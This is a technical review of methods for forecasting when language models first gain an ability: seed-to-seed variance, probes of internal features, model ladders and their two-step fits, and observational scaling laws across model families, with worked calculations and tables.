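Two models with the same size, recipe and training data can still end up with different abilities. Of the hundreds of addition models that Zhao and colleagues trained, some could add longer numbers and others could not. These runs also let the researchers distinguish the smallest size at which any run succeeds from the size at which most runs do. A single series of models does not separate these two sizes.

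Researchers trained 200 models at each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. When they varied the number of layers, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs still failed until the models were larger. In a similar task, counting up from one number to another, every one-layer model failed on sequences twice as long as those in its training data, however wide the model was. The one-layer failures look like a true limit of the design, whereas the larger models that failed did so by chance.

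With one run per size, a forecaster cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at the smallest size, 30% at the next and 60% at the third. If the forecaster trains one model of each size, all three will fail with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 25%, even though models of the smallest size can succeed. The forecaster would need 29 training runs at the smallest size to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success there.

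Larger models can also do worse over some range of sizes. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range in which average accuracy fell as models got wider, because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. In another experiment, they trained small models to turn English statements into questions. On sentences that required the correct grammatical rule, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero, so a developer who trained one model of each size could have seen the score fall from 70% to zero.

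The pretraining loss does little to predict which group a run will join. Across 80 seeds, the training loss formed a single smooth peak, while the loss on MMLU questions formed separate clusters. The training data also affected how likely a run was to join each group. In the partly reset language model with half a billion parameters, most runs scored near 0% when MMLU questions made up 5% of the further training, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. With a model three times the size, all runs reached that level already at 10%.

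These results come from partly reset models, so they may not fully extend to models trained from scratch. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, partly addressed this doubt by studying Pythia, a family of small language models with ten complete training runs at each of several sizes. They tested simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence. At the smallest sizes, some runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different points in training, and the larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

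The jumps coincided with changes in the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability, so it had been missing only a small part of what it needed. Finding that part required a model that had already succeeded, which a forecaster doesn't have. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary.

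Chance affects some abilities more than others. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern by finding what followed it earlier in the text. A formula based on batch size (the number of sequences processed per update) and context length matched the point in training when these heads formed, which varied little across three random seeds. The result shows that the timing of an abrupt change can be predictable, although three seeds would probably miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten.

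Scores also vary by chance with the choice of checkpoint. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025), a 13-billion-parameter model's scores kept fluctuating between checkpoints in every category of task except translation, as its answers to individual questions switched between right and wrong. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports stable scores on ten common datasets but large swings on its own tests of how models generalise, even when those tests measured probabilities instead of accuracy. A zero from the last checkpoint of a single run is therefore weaker evidence than zeros from several checkpoints of several runs.

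### Learning before the score moves

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to detect the useful internal features that their small models formed while the loss was nearly flat. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a particular quantity, such as the carry digit in a sum, from a network's internal state. They trained the probes on 10,000 examples and compared them with probes of a network with the same architecture but random weights, to check that the features came from the network's training.

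One of their tasks was breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points level by level and keeps a queue of points to visit next. The models had begun to represent this queue before the loss started to fall rapidly. Erasing the queue's representation from a trained model raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13, far more than erasing a random direction did, so the model was using it. Erasing the representation of a digit of the first number had no visible effect on 16-bit addition, but it raised the loss on 32-bit addition from almost zero to 0.79.

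Probing a single small model could therefore reveal progress that is not visible in its score, but it would be hard to predict from the result when a model will first succeed. Naidu and colleagues knew which features to look for because they knew the standard algorithm for each task, but nobody has a list of features for rebuilding a database or breaking into a company network. The features also did not always appear in the order in which the algorithm needs them, and many became harder to detect again after the loss had fallen, so a forecaster could not simply count the finished parts and estimate how many remained.

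Other researchers have looked for a general warning sign that does not require knowledge of the algorithm. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a model's internal representations use. RankMe changed before the model learned a hard task in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed. But the models learned the hard tasks late in training, so almost any early change would have come first, which weakens the evidence that RankMe is a useful warning sign. The step at which a model learned a given hard task also varied between seeds, typically by 300 to 3,600 training steps.

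Internal signals have been better than training loss at predicting which problems a model can already solve. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) measured the chance that each method ranks a solved problem above an unsolved one, which is 50% for guessing. Training loss reached 58%, a simple linear probe of the model's internal representations did no better, and a more complex probe reached 79%. But such probes learn from examples of success and failure, and a task that every model has failed has no successes to train them on.

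## Model ladders: forecasting from small models trained by one recipe

Models that differ in training data, design or test set-up can follow different curves, so fitting one curve to all of them is risky. A model ladder avoids most of this problem because its small models share the recipe planned for the large one. The developer fits curves to the small models' results and forecasts the large model's score before training it. These forecasts are often accurate when the small models can already do part of the task. When every small model scores at the floor, the developer can still predict the large model's loss, but not the task score that corresponds to that loss.

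### The two-step method

Most ladder forecasts use two curves. The loss step predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, or from its compute. The score step then predicts its score from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied this method to eight multiple-choice tests. Their loss step is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

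where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the training data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The forecaster fits all the constants to the ladder's results. L is a *task loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of the right answers. It is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

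A shorter version uses only training compute, L = A/C^α + E, where C is roughly 6ND. Bhagia and colleagues kept N and D separate because a small model trained on a lot of text can use the same compute as a larger model trained on less text but reach a different loss.

Their score step is a sigmoid:

score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise and k sets its steepness. In their fits a is negative, so b is the highest possible score and a + b is the floor. For MMLU, the two fitted curves are

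L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

score = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

One of the models they wanted to predict was a version of the open model OLMo 2, with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. The three terms of the loss step are 0.208, 0.095 and 0.450, so the predicted loss is 0.753. The score step turns this into 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−0.64)), or about 52%. The same curves give these values for the two ends of the ladder:

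| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the ladder | 0.19 billion | 3.8 billion | 1.43 | 27% |
| Largest in the ladder | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.94 | 39% |
| Model to predict | 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.75 | 52% |

The large model scored about 49%, and Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was off by 0.6 points. The hand calculation is further off because the published exponents are rounded to two decimal places. Changing the first exponent from 0.23 to 0.225 lowers the forecast to 49.6%.

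The ladder's MMLU scores rise from just above the 25% floor to 39%, so the score step has the start of a curve to extend. The ladder's 16 models together used about 1% of the compute of the two models they were meant to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The largest ladder model used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the two target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much. The forecasts came within 2 points on four of the eight tests and missed by about 4 points on average. On ARC-Challenge they were 10 and 11 points too low. A ladder that used only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute did much worse, with the error on MMLU rising from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

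Errors in the two steps can add up or cancel. For the smaller target model on ARC-Challenge, the loss step was off by 7.0%, the score step was off by 7.6% even when given the true loss, and the combined forecast was off by 16.9%. On BoolQ, the loss step was off by 11.4% and the score step by 4.3%, but the combined forecast was off by only 1.8%. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that both curves are right.

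### Which loss to use

The task loss ignores the probabilities of the wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues found strongly affect multiple-choice scores. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes them. Scores predicted from the true value of this loss were slightly more accurate on average than those predicted from the true task loss, and the ladder predicted the two losses about equally well across the eight tests. On MMLU, however, the ladder's prediction of the new loss was off by more than 4%, compared with 1.3% or less for the task loss, and the errors in the predicted scores grew from less than 1 point to 9 and 10 points.

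A small error in predicting the loss that includes wrong answers can also lead to a larger error in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, a model goes from guessing to 83% accuracy as this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65. For the larger target model, a 0.6% error in predicted loss contributed to a 2.9% error in predicted accuracy.

Loss on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, worked better than task loss on both ARC tests and worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. Bhagia and colleagues recommend a task-specific loss for new tasks, since web text may have little to do with them. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with statistics on individual tokens, such as how often the correct next token is among the model's top few guesses. They aim to help developers choose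 between designs or training data early on, when direct tests are not very informative. A forecaster would still need a second curve to convert any of these measures into a score.

Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to spot some unreliable forecasts in advance. Errors in the score step tended to be largest on tests where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated most over its last ten checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.82 for the smaller target model. This check detects noise, which they treat as a separate cause of failure from chance-level scores in the ladder.

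### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known ladder forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a model solves by writing code that passes tests. The company described it in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It skipped the loss and related the pass rate directly to compute:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The average is over problems, and OpenAI fitted the constants α and k to models trained with a thousand times less compute than GPT-4. The formula cannot be used for a problem with a measured pass rate of zero, because −ln 0 is infinite, so OpenAI included only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

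OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's chart shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. Forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI recorded these predictions before training finished, so they are strong evidence that pass rates can follow a trend. But it left out the problems on which GPT-4 might have been the first model to succeed.

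The smooth average also hides irregular results on single problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that a larger model sometimes did worse on a particular problem even though the average kept improving. A forecast of the average pass rate therefore can't be used to predict when a model will first solve a given problem.

Gadre and colleagues, whose results Lourie and colleagues later re-examined, used a similar method in 2024 to predict the error rate averaged over 17 tasks from a model's loss on C4 text. Averaging makes the trend smoother, but it can also hide a lift-off on a single task. If accuracy on one of the 17 tasks jumps from 25% to 60%, the average rises by only about 2 points.

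Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3, also in 2024, to predict the ARC-Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter model. It fitted the loss step to a ladder of small models. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how different scaling laws can fit the same runs, uses 133 runs from that ladder, with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. The finished model used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as the largest of them. Meta's forecast was only slightly too low, but it did not rely on the small models alone. To predict the score from the loss, Meta also used results from its older Llama 2 models, which were larger than any in the ladder.

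### When every model in the ladder is at the floor

The score step assumes that models with the same loss get the same score, whatever their size. Du and colleagues found good support for this in their experiments. Models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, performed alike at the same pretraining loss, as long as they shared a training corpus, tokenizer and architecture. A forecaster can therefore put small and large models on one curve.

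However, the method can fail because the same experiments found loss thresholds above which scores stay at chance. If every model in a ladder has a loss above the threshold, the forecaster has only the flat part of the curve. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher losses.

Suppose a ladder's models have losses of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 and all score 25% on a four-option test, and the loss step correctly predicts that the large model will have a loss of 0.75. With the ceiling at 100%, the floor at 25% and a steepness k of 40, the forecast depends on the midpoint:

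| Midpoint L₀ | Score at a loss of 1.0 | Forecast at a loss of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 25.2% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 25.0% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 25% |

No realistic test could use the ladder's scores to tell these three curves apart. Even a perfect loss forecast doesn't help, because it gives only the large model's position on the horizontal axis, and the forecaster also needs to know where on that axis the rise begins.

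Bhagia and colleagues add an artificial data point to every fit, with a loss of zero and a score of 100%, partly because their ladder models are too small to do well on some tasks. The point keeps the fit from failing, but all three curves in the table pass through it almost exactly, so it does little to distinguish between them. If every ladder model scores at the floor, the fitted midpoint will depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on noise in the scores.

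This problem appeared when the test format changed. In the main results, the model's answer is the option whose text gives it the lowest loss. In the more familiar exam format, the prompt lists the options and the model must pick a letter. Models do no better than chance in this format until they have several billion parameters, and the largest model in the ladder had only 1.3 billion.

The two target models' scores followed a pattern that the ladder had missed. They were random at first, rose rapidly, and then improved steadily. The rapid rise came at about 70,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model, at nearly the same point on every test. No single sigmoid could describe all three phases. Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the score step to checkpoints of the target models taken after the rapid rise.

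With those checkpoints, they predicted the final MMLU scores to within 0.4 points. But they needed results from up to half of the smaller model's training run and a quarter of the larger one's, compared with about 1% for the original ladder. By then both models had passed lift-off. A developer could use this method during a training run to predict the model's final score, but could not have used it before the run to predict that the model would start to succeed.

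### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, a group at Apple, dispense with the loss altogether. They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks that included school mathematics and programming as well as multiple-choice questions. For models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, they propose

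−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For a multiple-choice test, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They estimate the guessing rate from ten tiny models trained with less than 10^17 FLOP each.

The curve has only two constants, so two scores determine it. If one model scores 10% at 10^21 FLOP and another scores 25% at 10^22, then −ln Q falls from 2.30 to 1.39, a factor of 0.60. Another tenfold increase in compute reduces it to 0.83, for a predicted score of 43%. The same curve gives 2.2% at 10^20 FLOP and 0.17% at 10^19. The predicted score keeps shrinking as compute decreases but never reaches zero.

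Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across the 12 benchmarks, compared with 2.5 for the broken power law of Caballero and colleagues. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. In a separate comparison, their law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the loss step carrying over into the score step.

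Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors of more than 30 points when they predicted scores in a single step. A likely reason is that their single-step formula had seven constants, fitted to the final results of just 16 models. They were also predicting much further beyond their ladder. Krajewski and colleagues' results show that a simple direct law works well over short distances, but they don't show that it would beat the two-step method over a 200-fold increase in compute.

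Neither version solves the problem of a ladder whose models all score near chance. When fitting their law, Krajewski and colleagues dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because low scores were too noisy. If every run had scored that low, there would have been no data to fit. They report that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that differs by task, and that fits below it can be brittle. Their published errors are therefore for tasks on which models had already begun to score above chance.

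How much compute a model needs before it scores above chance also depends heavily on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained similar models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance, and they fitted the law only to the eight tests with scores more than 10 points above chance. A developer with that ladder might have concluded that far more compute was needed, when a different mixture of data would have been enough.

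### Marin's Delphi ladder

The Delphi ladder shows that loss can be much easier to predict than scores. Marin, an open project for training language models, released the ladder in 2026. Marin's *About Delphi* describes models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, using a recipe that sets model size and other settings for each compute budget. Before training the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, Marin published a forecast of its final loss based on runs that used at least 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

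Even with a shared recipe, accuracy depended on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods for predicting the seven largest Delphi runs from the 81 smallest. Marin's forecasts missed by an average of 0.018 units of loss. A standard formula in N and D, of the same form as Bhagia and colleagues' loss step, missed by 0.149 when fitted to the same small runs. The best method combined that formula with a general-purpose prediction model and missed by 0.009, although its predictions came after the results were known.

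Marin also forecast the loss of a different type of model, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active at a time, and Marin planned to train it with 10^23 FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project published a predicted loss of 2.252 and that the finished model's loss was lower. These public forecasts are better evidence than curves fitted afterwards, because Marin could not adjust them once it knew the result. They are still forecasts of loss, which was already falling smoothly in the small models.

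Forecasting Delphi's benchmark scores was harder because accuracy stayed near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even as the underlying probabilities improved, and the runs Marin used for its fit had no more than about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Marin therefore used the ladder to predict a smoother measure, either the log-probability of the options for multiple-choice tests or the loss per byte on reference answers for open-ended tests such as GSM8K. It then converted these predictions to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to models from outside the ladder.

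*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the 10^23 FLOP model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard scaling law fitted to Delphi models with up to 10^20 FLOP would have predicted about 13%, whereas a method that gives the small models hints came within 3 points of the actual score. Adding models with up to 10^22 FLOP, 100 times the previous limit, improved the standard forecast by only about 1 point.

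Krajewski and colleagues' errors on GSM8K imply that their largest models scored nearly 60% with less than half of that compute. A tenth of those models' training data came from a collection of worked mathematics problems. The tests may have differed in other ways, but such a large difference in results makes it hard to give a single amount of compute at which language models begin to solve school mathematics.

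Forecasts from Marin's borrowed curve could be wrong because models from other developers usually differ in training text or architecture, so they may get different scores at the same loss. Suppose the outside models' sigmoid has a floor of zero, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 30, and the new model's loss will be 0.05 above the sigmoid's midpoint. The borrowed curve then predicts a score of 18%. If the new model's own family needs a loss 0.05 lower to reach the same score, the right forecast is 5%. If the outside models instead score worse than the new family at the same loss, the forecast will be too low, and the forecaster will expect the first successes too late.

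A developer can borrow a curve only if some outside models have already succeeded. By 2026 this was easy for GSM8K, which many open models could partly solve. It would have been impossible for ProgramBench in early May 2026, when all nine models tested had failed every task. A developer with a good ladder might have accurately predicted the next model's loss on the source code of the original programs, but would have had no successful model from which to estimate how low that loss had to be.

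## Comparisons across many model families

A ladder includes only the small models that one developer can afford to train as an experiment. Public models cover a much wider range of compute, and some may already succeed occasionally at a task that every ladder model fails. But they differ in training data, design and post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product), so forecasters need a way to put them on one scale before fitting a curve.

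### The dispute over pairs of models

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a May 2022 LessWrong post, argued that the improvement on a task from one increase in model size does not help predict the improvement from the next. For each task, the post compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium one to a large one. If some tasks were simply easier to learn, the two gains should be positively correlated. For DeepMind's Gopher models, the correlation between gains up to 7 billion parameters and gains from 7 to 280 billion was about zero on both BIG-Bench and MMLU. For Google's PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in gains from 62 to 540 billion.

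Some readers attributed the lack of correlation to noise in the scores. The author replied that noise alone would make the correlation negative, because a medium model that scores well by luck makes the gain from the small model look larger and the gain to the large model look smaller. The correlation was negative among the smallest Gopher models, whose scores were close to chance. Other readers suggested that percentages hide differences near 0% and 100%, but the correlation for Gopher was still zero after the author converted the scores to logits.

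A better explanation is that each task follows an S-curve, and two or three model sizes are too few to show where each task is on its curve. Suppose two tasks have S-curves with the same slope, 5 logits per tenfold increase in compute, but task B's midpoint is at ten times the compute of task A's. Three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, could score 8%, 92% and 99.9% on task A and 0.1%, 8% and 92% on task B. Task A gains 85 points and then 8, while task B gains 8 and then 85. Although both curves are regular, a forecaster who saw only the first two models and relied on the gain between them would wrongly expect the third model to improve more on task A than on task B.

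Many of the models also did no better than guessing. One reader tried to predict the largest model's MMLU scores from those of three smaller models and could explain only 8% of the variation, but then pointed out that the smaller models were scoring at about chance, so their results were mostly noise. The post shows that the last gain does not predict the next one well, but it did not test a curve fitted to many models.

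### Sigmoids fitted to a longer series

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) ran that test on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen used the two-step method of ladder forecasts, but took the loss step from an existing scaling law. He converted each model's estimated loss into "scaled compute", the compute a model with the best balance of parameters and training tokens would need to reach the same loss. He then fitted a sigmoid to the weaker models' scores and checked it against the stronger models.

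Forecasts of aggregate scores one order of magnitude ahead missed by an average of 6 percentage points. For single BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points in the 2024 version of Owen's paper. More than half of these tasks had errors below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. The single-task forecasts were still clearly better than a baseline that predicted each task's average score. Owen concluded that earlier analyses had found no predictability because they examined too few models.

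Owen warned that forecasts need some prior progress, because steep rises are hard to predict far ahead from poorly performing models alone. The 6-point error therefore applies to curves that have already begun to rise. Even for those curves, the compute required was uncertain. Owen's extrapolation put human-level performance on BIG-Bench, a score of 80%, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, but 90% confidence of reaching that score required 5 × 10^26, about eight times as much.

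Another limitation of scaled compute is that it depends only on the number of parameters and training tokens, so two models can have the same scaled compute even if one had much better training data.

### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easy benchmarks instead of from its compute. This kind of scaling law is called observational because it relies on models that other people have already trained.

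Ruan and colleagues begin with a table of 77 base models from 21 families and their scores on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise each model's scores. They find these numbers using principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The first captures as much of the variation between models as one such sum can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97%. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

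If S stands for a model's three components, C for its training compute and Y for its score on the hard task, the method has two main equations:

S = θ log C + ν

logit(Y) = β·S + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Within a family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The constants β and α depend only on the task, so the forecaster can fit them to all the models at once.

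To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's predicted ability into Llama-2-equivalent compute, the compute that a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. For the Llama 2 models, they fit a straight line, β·S + α = w log C + b. Any other model's equivalent compute C′ then follows from

log C′ = (β·S + α − b) / w

Their published fit for two-digit multiplication is logit(Y) = 3.60 S₁ + 4.24 S₂ + 8.05 S₃ − 2.68. Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the same formula can be written in terms of the scores themselves:

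logit(Y) = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-C + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.8% on MMLU, 75.5% on the multilingual test XWinograd and 12.8% on HumanEval. With its other scores, the right side comes to −0.27, for a predicted multiplication score of 43%. The Llama 2 line for this task has w = 2.22 and b = −4.45, with compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. The equivalent compute is therefore 10^((−0.27 + 4.45)/2.22), or about 76 units, close to the 84 that Meta actually used. The same steps for three other models give:

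| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 35% | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 10% | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43% | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 33% | 4.9 × 10^22 |

Phi-1.5 and BLOOM have similar predicted scores, although BLOOM used about 330 times as much compute. Part of this gap exists because Phi-1.5's figure leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic training text. Even so, a curve fitted directly to compute would have to fit similar scores at very different amounts of compute.

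### The test on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then tested them on the 30 models that used more. They used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The formulas' forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on training compute or model size.

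Ruan and colleagues published the formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well, so the researchers probably had not merely tuned the method to their test set. However, the largest models were not a demanding test, because the published curves predict scores of about 90% or more on all four tasks for a Llama 2 model with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Models in the middle of the curves' rise are more informative.

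The method also worked on two collections of agent tasks, where a model must take a series of actions. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores using only models that scored more than 10 points lower. When they held out the top 20% of models on one collection instead of the top 10%, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

All these forecasts use the stronger model's own scores on the easy benchmarks, so they require a model that has already been trained and tested. A developer could use the method to decide whether a finished model needs an expensive test of a dangerous ability. To forecast the performance of a model that does not exist yet, the developer would first have to predict its scores on the easy benchmarks from its planned compute, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues found that predicting a task score from compute within a single family usually takes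 at least five models. Even then, in both families they tried, the forecast was accurate on one task and wrong on another.

### How close the fitted models were to the floor

Ruan and colleagues write that they can often forecast the jump using only models that score "slightly above random". Their published curves show how far above the floor a Llama 2 model would be at the compute limit for each fit:

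| Task | Compute limit (FLOP) | Score on the curve at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Persian questions | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2% |
| Word unscrambling | 8.4 × 10^22 | 9% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10^22 | 16% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10^22 | 18% |

For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of its usual value, because the usual limit included too many models with nearly perfect scores. At the usual limit, the subtraction curve is already at 84%. They also removed GSM8K from the easy benchmarks for these tasks, since scores on a test of school mathematics might directly reveal arithmetic ability.

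Limiting compute doesn't exclude every capable model either. Phi-1.5 is far below even the lower limit, but the formula gives it a 35% score on multiplication. Efficient models like this are one reason the method works, because they show part of the rise at a level of compute where most families still fail. They also add more successes to the fit than you would expect from the compute limit.

The Persian question task is the best evidence that the method can work near the floor. The curve is at 2% at the limit and reaches 50% only at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50 times as much compute. But few of the fitted models scored above the floor on this task, so its confidence interval may be wider, Ruan and colleagues report. On another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the forecast did not exactly match the actual rise. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the easy benchmarks may not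 cover the skill this task requires.

When they later applied the method to harder benchmarks, they chose only those on which at least some existing models had non-trivial scores, which excluded two benchmarks. They also raised the compute limit so that the fit would include more models with such scores. These choices are reasonable for fitting a curve, but they leave out cases where a forecaster has seen no successes at all.

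If every model scored zero, the forecaster would have to estimate three weights and a constant without any information about which abilities the task needs. Even with some successes, the weights can be implausible. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, a 5-point rise on XWinograd, which tests what pronouns refer to in several languages, multiplies the odds of success by more than five. Pronouns probably don't matter this much for subtraction, and the two scores more likely just happened to rise together in the fitted models. The formula could therefore fail for a new model with an unusual mix of strengths.

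### What the components measure

Other researchers have found the same redundancy in newer models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two components explained more than 90% of the variation. They also predicted the scores of 27 models, using only the scores of earlier models and a few of each model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error.

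Their method works with logits, so it has to raise scores of zero slightly. The size of that adjustment matters for the lowest scores, since replacing zero with 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the logit from −4.6 to −6.9. They included only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, so the method cannot predict results on a new test that nobody has run.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component in Ruan and colleagues' method is mostly a proxy for model size. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which then determine the scores, with some measurement error. In his comparison, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the observational scaling law. This matters for predicting first success because a hard new task is likely to differ from the benchmarks used to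 derive the components.

Other methods allow for more differences between families. *Sloth* (2024) notes that a single scaling law usually fails to predict scores across all families, so it uses many benchmarks to estimate a few underlying skills. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also accounts for differences between families and correlations between benchmarks. These methods can help with a new family that has few results, but they still need successes on the target task to link it to the underlying skills.

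### Whether the map from compute to scores stays still

A forecast of the compute needed for first success is useful only if the relationship between compute and scores lasts until someone trains the model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with about 5,000 existing and more than 2,000 newly tested models on six benchmarks. They did not fit the average score. They looked for a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed:

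q(z) = y₀ + A / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

z is the logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lower end of the curve, A is how far the curve rises, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure weights errors for models above the curve 49 times as heavily as equal errors for models below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next. If nothing had changed, 2% of the newer models should have been above it. On four of the six benchmarks, which cover knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, between 0% and 4% were. On the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, more newer models than expected were above the boundary, especially in the earliest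 comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

These checks measure drift over time, not extrapolation to larger models. Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only at amounts of compute found in both, to avoid extrapolating. It is also easy to score well on their measure of accuracy. Even a flat boundary that ignored compute missed its target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

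The 2% of models above the boundary also matter more for first success than the 98% below it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately exclude the very best scores because one exceptional result may come from leaked test questions. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the hard MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. They suspect that such isolated results often reflect overfitting to the benchmark, though they did not investigate this one. Ignoring it makes sense when planning a training budget, but a single real exception would be enough to show that some model can carry out an attack.

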